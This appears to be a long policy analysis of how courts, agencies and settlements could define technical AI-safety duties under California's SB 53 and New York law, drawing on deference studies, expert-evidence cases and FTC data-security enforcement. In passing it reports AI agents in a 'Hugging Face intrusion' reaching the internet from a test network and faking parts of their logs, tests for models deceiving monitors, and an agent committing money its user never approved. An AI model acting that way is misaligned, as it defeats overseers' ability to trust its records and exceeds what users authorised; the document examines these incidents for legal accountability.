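The office would answer that somebody has to choose a threshold and the legislature gave no one else rulemaking power. This is the better argument, because a reporting threshold is an ordinary detail of a reporting scheme, while the smoking rules created a scheme that the legislature had repeatedly declined to enact. But the argument would be much safer if section 1429 named the term.

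A California court applying the identical words in SB 53 would owe DIGIT's rule no deference, since DIGIT does not administer California law, though the court might find the rule's reasoning useful. Expertise alone does not determine any of these results. Even if California hired fifty engineers for its emergency office, their reading of "materially" would only be advice to a judge. DIGIT's rule would bind developers mainly because the legislature delegated power to DIGIT and DIGIT followed the required procedure.

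### Whether the doctrine changes who wins

The choice of test matters in part because judges reach different results under different tests. The best evidence is Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), which covers 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won 77.4% of the time when the court applied *Chevron*, 56.0% under *Skidmore* and 38.5% when the court gave no deference. An earlier study they cite found much smaller differences at the Supreme Court, where the corresponding rates were 76.2%, 73.5% and 66.0%.

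These differences do not prove that the test caused the result. Judges chose which test to apply, and a judge who already agreed with an agency may have been more willing to apply *Chevron*. Judges' views of a regulation may also have affected the results within *Chevron*, because a judge who disliked a regulation could avoid deferring to it by finding the statute clear. Agencies won 39.0% of the time when courts found the statute clear and stopped at the first step, but 93.8% of the time when courts went on to the second.

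In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) found a similar pattern in 91 decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. They work for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation. Agencies won 52 of the 91 cases (57%). The table compares their results with Barnett and Walker's, leaving out five cases in which courts followed earlier rulings upholding the agency.

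| Courts and period | How the court approached the agency's reading | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals courts, 2003–2013 | Applied *Chevron* | 77.4% |
| Federal appeals courts, 2003–2013 | Applied *Skidmore* | 56.0% |
| Federal appeals courts, 2003–2013 | Gave no deference | 38.5% |
| Lower federal courts after *Loper Bright* | Found that Congress had left the agency discretion | 16 of 18 |
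| Lower federal courts after *Loper Bright* | Read the statute independently, using *Skidmore* factors | 8 of 15 |
| Lower federal courts after *Loper Bright* | Read the statute independently, without them | 19 of 34 |
| Lower federal courts after *Loper Bright* | Found the statute clear | 4 of 19 |

The agencies' 16 wins in 18 cases are weaker evidence for express delegation than they seem, because a court's finding that Congress left the agency discretion often largely decides the case, and a judge may make that finding more readily when the regulation seems sensible. Agencies won 53% of the cases in which courts used the *Skidmore* factors and 56% of those in which they did not. This is discouraging for an agency that has only a right to be heard, though the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

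Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), a reply from a group that opposed *Chevron*, accepts the figures but argues that agencies win less often now because *Chevron* had encouraged them to exceed their powers. It also says that a judge who identifies a delegation and enforces its limits is doing more than *Chevron* required. The win rates cannot settle this argument, because a lower rate could mean that courts are correcting overreach or blocking lawful rules.

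New regulations have done particularly badly in court. In the first six months after *Loper Bright*, Craig counted 37 federal rulings on direct challenges to new rules, and challengers won at least some relief in 31. Over the same period, courts fully upheld 54 of 76 agency orders, which include permits and enforcement decisions. These figures may overstate the risk to DIGIT, whose rules will all be new, because several of the rulings were about the same few contested rules, including one on gender identity in schools, and Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway.

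Craig also describes a dispute in which the choice of doctrine made no difference. Three federal trial courts agreed with the Federal Communications Commission, which had held since 2003 that a mobile phone user can be a "residential" telephone subscriber. A New York court reached that answer by reading the statute independently, a California court relied mainly on power that Congress had delegated to the commission, and an Ohio court found the commission's view persuasive.

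The broadest study, *Deference Realities* (2026), found that agencies did not consistently win more often in periods when the law required judges to defer more. It used language models, trained on experts' annotations, to classify outcomes in about 500,000 published federal appellate and Supreme Court cases since 1875. It suggests that courts lack the time to examine most agency decisions afresh, and that in the few cases judges care about, any doctrine is flexible enough to allow the result they want.

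It also warns that agencies adapt to how strict they expect judges to be. Suppose an agency that expects strict judges adopts 10 cautious readings and wins on 7. If it expected lenient judges, it might also adopt 10 bolder readings, and win on 9 of the cautious ones and 5 of the bold ones. Its success rate would be 70% in both cases, but courts would have upheld 14 readings instead of 7. Deference could therefore have a large effect on regulation without changing how often agencies win.

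Experience in technical fields suggests that a specialist agency can do well without *Chevron*. *FDA After Loper Bright* reviews litigation against the Food and Drug Administration in the decade before 1984. The agency generally won cases about the meaning of its statutes, and with one possible exception, none of its losses would clearly have been a win under *Chevron*. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* finds that the ruling has not yet substantially disrupted health regulation. However, the FDA had decades of experience and a large scientific staff, which DIGIT lacks.

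On this evidence, the formal test probably matters less in court than lawyers' attention to it suggests. It may matter more inside an agency, where officials decide which readings are worth the risk of a lawsuit. These win rates all come from federal courts, so they are only a rough guide to how state judges in New York or California would treat a state office.

### What would settle the question

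New York's legislature could settle most of the legal question with one amendment, adding the words "as defined by regulations" of the office to the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk." Congress did much the same for nuclear safety hazards. Bullock recommended a similar grant of authority to define "frontier model" and expected both liberal and conservative judges to accept it. California would also need to give an office the power to make rules. Without such an amendment in New York, the Court of Appeals will have to settle the question when it reviews a rule made under section 1429.

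It will take longer to learn whether it matters in practice who has the final say over a term's meaning. California and New York use the same phrase, but only New York has an office, DIGIT, that can define it by rule. If DIGIT does so, and courts in both states then consider similar incidents, researchers could compare how often the judges agree and how far each relies on the rule. They would also need to know which readings DIGIT drafted but dropped for fear of losing in court, because a study of win rates would miss them.

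## How courts have handled technical evidence

If a case about falsified activity logs comes before a California court, the judge will have no agency rule on what such logs show about a model. She will have to learn this from expert witnesses, most of them hired by the parties. Supporters of a specialist regulator doubt that a judge or jury without technical training can get such questions right. Courts have faced similar questions in other fields for decades, and researchers have checked some of their answers against later science or higher courts' decisions.

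### How judges screen and find experts

In federal court, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told judges to check that the expert's method is reliable and fits the facts in dispute. Judges can consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong answers, and whether the field generally accepts it. The older federal test, from 1923, concerned only general acceptance.

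Judges became stricter about expert evidence after *Daubert*. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, a survey of how judges handle experts, cites Dixon and Gill's analysis of reported opinions. The likelihood that an expert's reliability came into question rose from 68–71% in the four years before the ruling to 76–89% in the four years after. Judges also found experts unreliable more often. These increases are evidence of more scrutiny, but they don't establish that judges excluded the right experts.

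The main suits over the Hugging Face intrusion are in California's state courts, where the leading case on expert testimony is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A dental implant company with yearly profits of about $101,000 claimed that a botched clinical trial had cost it between $200 million and more than $1 billion. Its expert assumed that the company would have grown like the industry's leaders because it was equally innovative. California's Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right to exclude the expert's testimony. Judges must exclude opinions that are speculative, that rest on material no expert could reasonably use, or that the material does not support, but they must not choose between competing scientific views.

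Under *Sargon*, a court might exclude an expert's claim, based on one hacking test, that a model had raised the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack tenfold, but it would almost certainly admit an expert's explanation of how OpenAI's test network came to have a route to the internet.

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question, and California judges have a similar power. Judges seldom use this power. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed federal judges to find out why, and only about a fifth of those who replied had ever appointed an expert. Those who had tended to choose people they already knew. A judge can also take advice from a technical adviser who does not testify, or give part of the work to a special master, an outsider with delegated powers. Legislatures can also create specialist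 courts, as Congress has for patent appeals and vaccine injuries.

### How well judges understand scientific method

The best-known evidence against relying on generalist judges is *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), a telephone survey of a representative sample of 400 state judges, with a response rate of 71%. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific theory must be open to disproof by some possible observation, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. Nearly all of the judges surveyed supported the gatekeeping role that *Daubert* gives them.

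Error rates would matter a great deal in an AI case. If a developer's test finds no sign that a model can deceive its monitor, the judge needs to know how often the test misses models that can. But the survey is 25 years old and measured what judges could explain in an interview. In a real case, lawyers for both sides would have weeks to explain an error rate to the judge and good reason to correct each other's mistakes.

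The judges gave general acceptance more weight than any other *Daubert* factor, a less noticed result that may be more worrying for AI. Relying on general acceptance is sensible in a mature science, because the judge can draw on a consensus she could not have reached herself. But few methods for evaluating frontier models are generally accepted yet, and many of the people whose acceptance would count work for companies likely to be sued.

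### Patent judges and their reversal rates

Patent law provides the most data on how judges read technical language. A patent ends in "claims", sentences that define what the inventor owns, and the judge must decide what their terms mean to someone skilled in the field. In a patent for a medical needle, for example, she might have to decide whether a "slot" can be an opening of any width. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, a specialist court that hears all patent appeals, then reviews her reading. Interpreting "loss of control" would be a fairly similar task for a judge.

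In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Schwartz (2008) collected 952 appeals over the meaning of patent terms, decided between April 1996 and June 2007. The Federal Circuit found at least one misread term in 38.2% of them, and it reversed the decision or sent the case back because of the error in 29.7%. By comparison, federal appeals courts reversed fewer than 13% of ordinary civil cases in 2007.

Experience did not seem to help judges interpret patent claims. Those whose readings had already been through several appeals were reversed about as often as those facing their first. In *Courting Specialization*, Schwartz (2009) found nearly the same reversal rate at the International Trade Commission, a federal agency whose judges hear almost nothing but patent cases.

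| Who read the patent | Appeals | Reversed or sent back over the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge with no earlier appeal of this kind | 453 | 29.6% |
| Trial judge with one earlier appeal | 197 | 27.4% |
| Trial judge with two | 106 | 30.2% |
| Trial judge with three | 56 | 28.6% |
| Trial judge with four | 30 | 50.0% |
| Trial judge with five or more | 72 | 27.8% |
| Judges in the five busiest patent districts | 348 | 30.7% |
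| Trade commission's specialist judges | 29 | 31.0% |

The 50% figure is probably due to chance, since it comes from only 30 appeals. The trade commission's figure is also uncertain, because one more reversal would have raised it by more than three percentage points. But a larger experiment had a similar result. In 2011 Congress set up a pilot program that steered patent cases in fourteen districts to judges who had volunteered for them. Semet (2019), in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*, studied cases filed in the first five years and found that the Federal Circuit reversed the volunteers no less often than other judges, even after she controlled for the legal issue and the judge's experience. She warns that the two groups may have heard different kinds of cases.

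Experience as a temporary member of the Federal Circuit did go with fewer reversals for trial judges. Lemley and Miller (2014), in *If You Can't Beat 'Em, Join 'Em*, found that the court later faulted 15.7% of the readings by judges who had sat with it on such a case, against 33.1% for judges who had never been temporary members. They attribute the difference mainly to personal relationships with the appeal judges. If they are right, a reversal rate partly measures how much the appeal judges trust a colleague.

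Other signs also suggest that reversal rates are a poor measure of accuracy. The share of cases that the Federal Circuit reversed or sent back over a misreading fell from 41.6% in 2004 to 19.4% in 2006, and trial judges are very unlikely to have improved that much in two years. Schwartz also cites research by Wagner and Petherbridge in which the result depended on which appeal judges heard the case. Some patent terms may have no single correct meaning, and the same could easily be true of "material" in SB 53.

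These studies weaken the case for a specialist AI court staffed by lawyers, but they are much weaker evidence against an agency. Most of the trade commission's judges knew patent law well but had no scientific training, so we can't infer much from the studies about how engineers would have done. An agency with rulemaking power can also choose a meaning for an uncertain term and publish it in advance, while a trial judge has to guess which meaning a higher court will prefer.

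### The breast implant litigation

In 1991 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded $7.3 million to a woman who blamed her silicone breast implants for her connective tissue disease. Scientists had published very little on whether implants caused such diseases. Thousands of other women sued, and in 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a settlement worth about $4.25 billion. Some 440,000 women filed claims, more than the settlement could cover. Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995. In February 1996 it asked the bankruptcy court to appoint a neutral panel of scientists (*In re Dow Corning*).

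Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing about 27,000 federal cases, had turned down a similar suggestion in 1994. He thought a panel would be expensive and that the science was moving too fast for the panel's conclusions to be very useful. In 1996 he changed his mind and appointed four specialists in immunology, epidemiology, rheumatology and toxicology. They reported in November 1998 that the evidence did not support a link between implants and these diseases.

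*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) evaluated the experiment for the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts. Pointer's process took three years and cost about $1 million, plus more than $1 million for lawyers to represent the scientists. In March 2001 the court was still editing the panel's videotaped testimony for use at trials.

Judge Robert Jones in Oregon, who had about 70 of the cases, moved much faster. He asked his first cousin, a medical professor, to help find four technical advisers, and no lawyer objected. The advisers reported within about four months and cost about $76,000 in total. Three found little scientific support for the women's experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought the methods of the women's epidemiologists were broadly sound. Jones, who still had to make the decision himself, excluded those epidemiologists' testimony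 on other grounds.

Hooper and colleagues report that the conclusions of both panels agreed with later reviews by independent scientists, so generalist judges with neutral help reached an answer that held up. But the answer came too late to affect most of the money. When Pointer's panel reported, California Healthline's *Silicone Implants* noted that three manufacturers had already made settlement offers and that the report would not change them, though it might push more women to accept.

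Probably no one could have given a confident answer in 1991, because the first large studies appeared only in 1994 and 1995. But a regulator with power over sales can demand studies before a product reaches customers, while a court usually has to work with whatever studies exist when somebody sues.

### A court that overruled a profession

Barbara Helling complained of eye irritation for about five years, and her eye doctors blamed her contact lenses. When they finally measured the pressure in her eyes in 1968, she was 32 and glaucoma had already destroyed most of her field of vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The jury found for the doctors, but in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) Washington State's Supreme Court held them negligent because the test was cheap and harmless.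 The court cited *The T.J. Hooper*, the case in which two tugs had no working radios.

In this decision, the judges concluded that the profession's rules were too lax, even though no expert had testified that the doctors broke them. An industry's standard-setters may not reach that conclusion about their own rules.

It is less clear whether the judges were right, because they considered the price of the test but not the harm from false alarms. Doctors would have to test 25,000 young people to find one with glaucoma. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy ones, about 1,250 of them would be sent for further examination. The judges saw the patient with glaucoma but none of these healthy people. A court could make the same mistake about software that monitors AI agents if it considered only the escape that an alarm would have caught. Washington's legislature tried to restore the profession's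 standard in 1975, and few courts in other states have followed *Helling*.

### The vaccine court's test cases

Since 1988, people who believe a vaccine injured them have had to bring their claims first to special masters at the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. The special masters are lawyers, but they regularly hear medical evidence. According to Judge Dyk of the Federal Circuit, about 5,000 families eventually filed claims that vaccines had caused autism. In 2002 the court combined the claims in a single proceeding, and the families' lawyers later chose test cases for each theory of how vaccines might cause autism.

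Three special masters each heard two cases, the first on the theory that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine acted together with thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, to cause autism, and the second on the theory that thimerosal alone did. *The Autism Proceedings*, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' own account, lists 939 medical articles, 50 expert reports and 28 expert witnesses for the first three cases. A typical vaccine case has about ten articles. The special masters ruled against the families in the first three cases in February 2009 and in the other three in March 2010. Judges upheld the first three rulings, and the Federal Circuit upheld the two that were appealed to it.

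The results agree with the large studies of vaccines and autism. The court used six cases to examine the science behind thousands of claims, and because three special masters wrote separately, readers could see whether they agreed. But the first decisions came more than six years after the proceeding began, partly because the families tried to obtain evidence from similar litigation in Britain.

### What carries over to frontier models

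Judges in the implant and vaccine cases had data on large numbers of people. In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996), Judge Jones of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon wanted studies showing that implants more than doubled the risk of disease. If 10 in 10,000 women without implants fall ill, and 20 in 10,000 with them, implants account for half of the second group's illnesses, so there is a 50% chance that they caused any one of those illnesses. If the risk more than doubles, implants are more likely than not to be the cause. Nobody can do that calculation for model escapes, because too few have happened in comparable conditions.

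However, a court may not need statistics to work out what caused a particular intrusion, because an AI agent's actions, unlike the start of a disease, normally leave a record. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face case had faked parts of their logs, so an expert would have to compare those logs with records the agents could not alter, such as Hugging Face's own, as computer crime investigators routinely do.

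The vaccine court's 939 articles were published research, so the families' experts could read them as easily as the government's experts could. In a case about a frontier model, the most important tests may be the developer's unpublished ones. Discovery can produce the results, but an outside expert may also need to run the model. A judge would have to order that access and set security conditions. Without access, the expert might have to guess, and judges must exclude guesses under *Sargon*, so a developer could benefit from having kept its evidence private.

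Pointer's worry about fast-moving science applies more strongly to AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 512 in the three years that Pointer's panel took, and by a factor of two in the four months that the Oregon advisers took. A slow panel could still decide correctly whether a company had been careless three years earlier, but other developers would learn much less from the answer.

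Finding neutral experts would also be harder. Even in medicine, one member of Pointer's panel turned out to have asked a defendant for money for an unrelated conference. Pointer kept the panel member but let the plaintiffs' lawyers ask about the request at length. Most people who have studied a frontier model from the inside have worked for a developer or needed its permission. Judges could avoid part of the problem by choosing experts from related fields. Thousands of security engineers with no ties to an AI company could judge whether OpenAI had isolated its test network properly, but far fewer people could say whether a model's written reasoning shows an intention to deceive.

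### Judging conduct without settling the science

Defenders of courts can answer many of these criticisms by pointing out that a judge can often decide whether a company behaved reasonably without deciding how its model works. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that courts should use the log of an agent's instructions and actions to find the point at which it went beyond what its user had authorized, rather than try to reconstruct what happened inside a neural network. In one of the paper's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A judge can see from the log that he never approved the payment, without having to work out why the agent made the offer.

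The reply works well for the Hugging Face intrusion, because a court could ask the kinds of questions judges ask about factories and hospitals: who had checked the test network, why nobody stopped the tests when staff saw unauthorized messages in May, and what a proper barrier would have cost.

Judging conduct works less well when what counts as reasonable depends on a disputed probability. The judges in *Helling* were judging conduct, but they still needed to know how often the test raised a false alarm. The approach is weakest for the wording of SB 53, because whether a deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" depends on the model and the world, not on how careful the company was. Similarly, OpenAI's compliance in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex may depend on whether the model really has long-range autonomy. A court could avoid deciding that only by accepting OpenAI's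 own judgement.

### What the first AI cases could show

LASST and Attorney General Bonta have sued over the same intrusion in the same San Francisco court. If different judges hear the suits and reach similar conclusions about which precautions were available, that would be some evidence that generalist courts can handle technical questions. The evidence would be stronger if independent security engineers later read the rulings and agreed with the reasoning. If a neutral expert reported within a few months, that would also count in the courts' favour, because it would show that the Oregon method works outside medicine.

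The case for relying on courts would be weaker if they reached contradictory findings on the same facts, misread what a safety test measures, or excluded a plaintiff's expert because only the developer had the data. A reversal on appeal would matter much less, since the patent studies suggest it may only show that two courts disagreed over an unclear term.

A fair comparison would also need an agency's answer to a similar question. If New York's DIGIT office ever publishes its reasons for treating an incident as reportable, researchers could give those reasons and a judge's to outside specialists, with the names removed, and ask which made better use of the evidence. This comparison won't be possible if the parties settle before a judge rules on the experts, and the history of the implant litigation suggests they may well settle.

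## How enforcement and settlements have defined technical duties

A settlement produces no court ruling, but other companies can still learn from it what an enforcer expects. If most cases against AI developers settle, California's need for a rule-maker depends partly on whether complaints and settlements with individual companies can together form a standard that others can follow. Data security is the best field for testing this. Most American businesses have long had a legal duty to keep "reasonable" security, and enforcers have had to define much of what that word means.

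### The FTC's complaints and consent orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has policed data security mainly under a statute that forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Congress deliberately left "unfair" undefined in the original 1914 law, after a committee concluded that even if it listed 20 unfair practices, people would invent others. The FTC proposed a test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress enacted a version of it in 1994. Under that version, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

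The FTC investigates in private. If its staff conclude that a company broke the law, they draft a complaint listing what the company did wrong and an order setting out what it must do. Most companies sign the order without admitting liability, which makes it a consent order. The FTC then publishes the documents, takes comments for 30 days and decides whether to make the order final. A typical data-security order requires a comprehensive security program and regular outside assessments, often for 20 years. Companies usually pay nothing for the original violation, so they have little reason to fight. If they later break the order, they can face a penalty for each breach. Becker's *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice* (2020) reports that all but one of the FTC's data-security cases had ended in a consent decree.

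In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue that these settlements work like common law, the body of rules that judges build case by case. They reviewed 154 privacy and security complaints and found that all but six had led to settlements. No settlement binds another company, but the FTC rarely departs from its earlier ones, its staff cite them in internal memos, and lawyers study each new one to advise clients. By 2014, the accumulated complaints had faulted companies for practices that included storing personal data unencrypted, leaving known flaws unrepaired, keeping data they no longer needed and throwing files into unsecured dumpsters.

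The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* argues that more than 50 FTC complaints and settlements may not add up to common law, because the FTC's procedure differs so much from ordinary litigation. In a trial, the defendant contests the facts and the judge explains which ones mattered. But an FTC complaint often lists several failings as unreasonable "taken together", so a reader can't tell whether any one of them would have been enough. Becker suggests that companies use the comment periods to press the FTC for clearer explanations.

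David Vladeck, who used to run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff would not bring "a close case" to the commissioners. They quote this in the FTC's favour, though it may be the best evidence against their thesis. Avoiding close cases is a sensible use of a small budget, but the resulting settlements describe clear failures and don't show where acceptable practice ends. A developer reading similar settlements about AI would learn not to run hacking tests on a network with an open route to the internet, but not how closely it must watch agents on a network that it has sealed fairly well.

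### Wyndham and fair notice

The US Constitution does not let the government punish people under a law that gives them no fair notice of what it prohibits. The hotel company Wyndham relied on this principle when the FTC sued it in 2012 over three intrusions by hackers in 2008 and 2009. Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015) puts the alleged damage at more than 619,000 payment cards and $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security practices the law required, but a federal appeals court rejected that defence in August 2015.

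In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015), Judge Ambro reasoned that the notice a company deserves depends on who is interpreting the law. When a court defers to an agency's reading, the company is entitled to know that reading with "ascertainable certainty", because an agency may choose a stricter reading than a judge would and is harder to predict. When a court interprets a civil statute on business conduct for itself, the company need only have been able to foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful. Wyndham was entitled only to this lesser notice because it had insisted seven times that no FTC interpretation deserved deference.

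The statutory test compares the likely harm to consumers with the cost of better security, much as the Hand formula does, and Ambro thought Wyndham could have made that comparison. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at all at critical points in its network. After the second break-in, Wyndham had little reason to be surprised that its security might fail the test.

Ambro also considered which FTC publications could have given Wyndham notice. A 2007 guide for businesses had recommended firewalls, encryption and strong passwords. He also found earlier complaints useful, and matched five allegations against Wyndham with five in a 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor. But he agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were "of little use", since they contain no admission of liability and concern what a company must do in future. This counts against the view that settlements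 make law, because the notice came from the complaints rather than the orders that settled them. Ambro conceded that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read FTC complaints.

SB 53's penalties are also civil and apply only to large businesses, so a California judge who followed Ambro would probably reject a claim that "materially" is too vague to enforce. A developer that failed to report an incident after August 2026 might have a better argument, because the Office of Emergency Services' lenient answer about OpenAI made liability harder to foresee.

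### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

Wyndham's defence concerned the statute, whereas LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, attacked the order the FTC issued after finding a violation. LimeWire, a music-sharing program running on the billing manager's computer against company policy, had exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A security firm downloaded the file in February 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, the firm arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

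The FTC issued its complaint in August 2013. The agency's administrative judge dismissed it, but the commissioners reversed him in July 2016 and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. An appeals court threw out the order in June 2018, almost five years after the complaint and ten years after the exposure. By then LabMD had stopped operating.

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), Judge Tjoflat assumed that the laboratory's poor security had been an unfair practice but held that the FTC's order to maintain a reasonable security program was unenforceable. He imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had left out some measure, "x". LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable program does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC would testify that it does. The order would not help the judge choose between them, so the FTC could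 not prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, and the court would end up managing the company. Vagueness also mattered because each violation, or each day of one, could cost $41,484. Tjoflat suggested that a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs might have been easy to enforce.

A statute can still usefully require "reasonable" care after the ruling, because a jury can decide afterwards that a company was careless. It is harder for a judge to punish a company for disobeying an order to be careful. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that most of the FTC's existing data-security orders had similar requirements. Much of the supposed common law therefore consisted of terms that this court would not have enforced. The FTC began writing more specific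 orders in 2019.

*LabMD* does not bind the state court hearing Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI. But if that court only ordered OpenAI to test its models safely, it would later face the same two experts. It could mostly avoid them by ordering OpenAI to disconnect test machines from the internet and have a person watch the agents during hacking tests.

### The 2021 Safeguards Rule

The FTC can make rules about unfair practices in general, but Solove and Hartzog describe the procedure as so burdensome that it is largely ineffective. The agency can make rules more easily for financial firms outside banking, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans, because Congress told it in 1999 to set security standards for them. Its first Safeguards Rule, in force from 2003, required a security program "appropriate" to each firm's size and activities, and left firms to work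 out most of the details.

In 2021 the FTC added specific requirements. Firms must now encrypt customer information, require a second proof of identity besides a password, and put a qualified person in charge of security. Firms that don't monitor their systems continuously must also have someone try to break into them every year. The smallest firms are exempt from some of the requirements. Some judgement remains, because a firm may replace the second proof of identity with "reasonably equivalent" controls, but examiners have much less to argue about.

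The FTC took almost seven years to require precautions that it had been calling for in complaints since the 2000s. It opened its review in 2016, proposed the list in 2019, adopted it in October 2021 and required firms to comply with most of it from June 2023. The delay had one benefit, since by then a long run of cases had shown which precautions nearly every firm needed. Two commissioners still dissented because they thought the list was too prescriptive. The list also covers only the financial firms, so the FTC's standard for most other companies is still "reasonable".

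### California's 2016 breach report

The closest precedent for an attorney general defining a technical duty comes from California itself. Since 2005 state law has required businesses to protect personal information with "reasonable security procedures and practices". In February 2016 Attorney General Kamala Harris published a report on the 657 large breaches that organizations had reported to her office over four years. Hunton's *California Attorney General Releases Report Defining "Reasonable" Data Security* (2016) quotes the report as saying that failing to implement every applicable item on a list called the Critical Security Controls "constitutes a lack of reasonable security". The 20-item list came from the Center for Internet Security, a private nonprofit. The report came eleven years after the law took effect and, according to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Releases Data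 Breach Report* (2016), was the office's first guidance on what it considered reasonable.

Hogan Lovells' *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General* calls the California attorney general's report a "striking effort to regulate-by-report". Like the office's other guidance, the report was not binding, so an attorney general would still have had to argue in each case that a company without the report's controls had been unreasonable.

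It is unclear whether any court has accepted the 20 controls as a minimum. California's legislature did not adopt them in 2018 when it let consumers sue over some data breaches. It kept the word "reasonable" and left it undefined. The state's privacy agency has since written rules on security audits, in force from January 2026, with their own list of topics. Ohio's safe harbour does name the controls, but only as one of several frameworks a company can follow to gain a legal defence.

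Counting court decisions may understate the report's influence, because a cautious company could adopt the controls to stay out of trouble. But the report did not specify what would happen if the list changed, so even a cautious company would have had a problem after the Center for Internet Security reorganized the 20 controls into 18 in 2021.

### The limits of old statutes

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, tried to apply an accounting law to computer security when it sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. Hackers working for Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and many customers, including federal agencies, had installed it. One claim relied on a statute that requires companies to keep "internal accounting controls" strong enough to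 prevent unauthorized access to their assets, which the SEC argued included defences against hackers.

Judge Paul Engelmayer disagreed in July 2024, holding that the phrase concerns financial accounting, as SDNY Blog's *Judge Engelmayer Securities Law Requiring Internal Accounting Controls Does Not Reach Cybersecurity* reports. But he let the SEC pursue fraud claims based on the "Security Statement" on the company's website, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*.

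Those claims never went to trial. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) reports that the parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but the SEC dropped the case in November without settlement conditions, apart from a waiver of claims against the government. In its notice of the dismissal, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC wrote that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The two years of litigation ruled out one reading of "accounting controls" but did not clarify how much security is enough.

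Engelmayer's ruling is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce SB 53's duty to follow a published safety plan, because the surviving claim concerned the company's public description of its own practices. The ruling is less of a threat to Bonta's current suit than it might seem, because "unfair" and "public nuisance" are much broader terms than "accounting controls", and a judge would not have to stretch them as far to cover an AI test that went wrong.

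### What the states won from the tobacco companies

An FTC consent order on data security looks very modest beside the 1998 tobacco settlement. Mississippi sued the main cigarette makers in 1994 to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and most other states followed with their own suits. In November 1998, 46 states settled jointly with the four largest companies, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, close their main lobbying group and open millions of internal documents to the public.

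The settlement was clearest where it prohibited things anyone could see, such as billboards, and it even specified how large a sign outside a shop could be. The companies' promise not to target young people "directly or indirectly" was much harder to apply. California sued R.J. Reynolds in 2001 over advertisements in magazines with many teenage readers. A trial judge fined the company $20 million in 2002, and in 2004 an appeals court agreed that the company had broken its promise but sent the penalty back for reconsideration. The states had therefore moved part of the argument from the meaning of a statute to the meaning of a contract, as SB 53 does by requiring a developer to follow its own framework.

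The tobacco settlement set no standards for what a cigarette could contain, and Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration the power to set them until 2009. The settlement also tied the companies' yearly payments to how many cigarettes they sell, so states lose money when people stop smoking. An AI settlement that paid states a share of developers' revenue could give attorneys general a similar reason to be lenient with those developers.

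### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

| Route | Time taken | What other companies could follow afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *Wyndham* | About 3 years from suit to appeal ruling | A cost-benefit test, with earlier complaints as examples |
| *LabMD* | Almost 5 years from complaint to appeal ruling | Nothing new on security, since the ruling was about how to write orders |
| Safeguards Rule | Almost 7 years from review to compliance | A list of precautions, for some financial firms |
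| California breach report | 11 years from statute to report | A private list with no binding force |
| SolarWinds | 2 years from suit to dismissal | Nothing new on adequate security |
| Tobacco settlement | 4½ years from first suit to settlement | Firm limits on advertising and a vague promise about young people |

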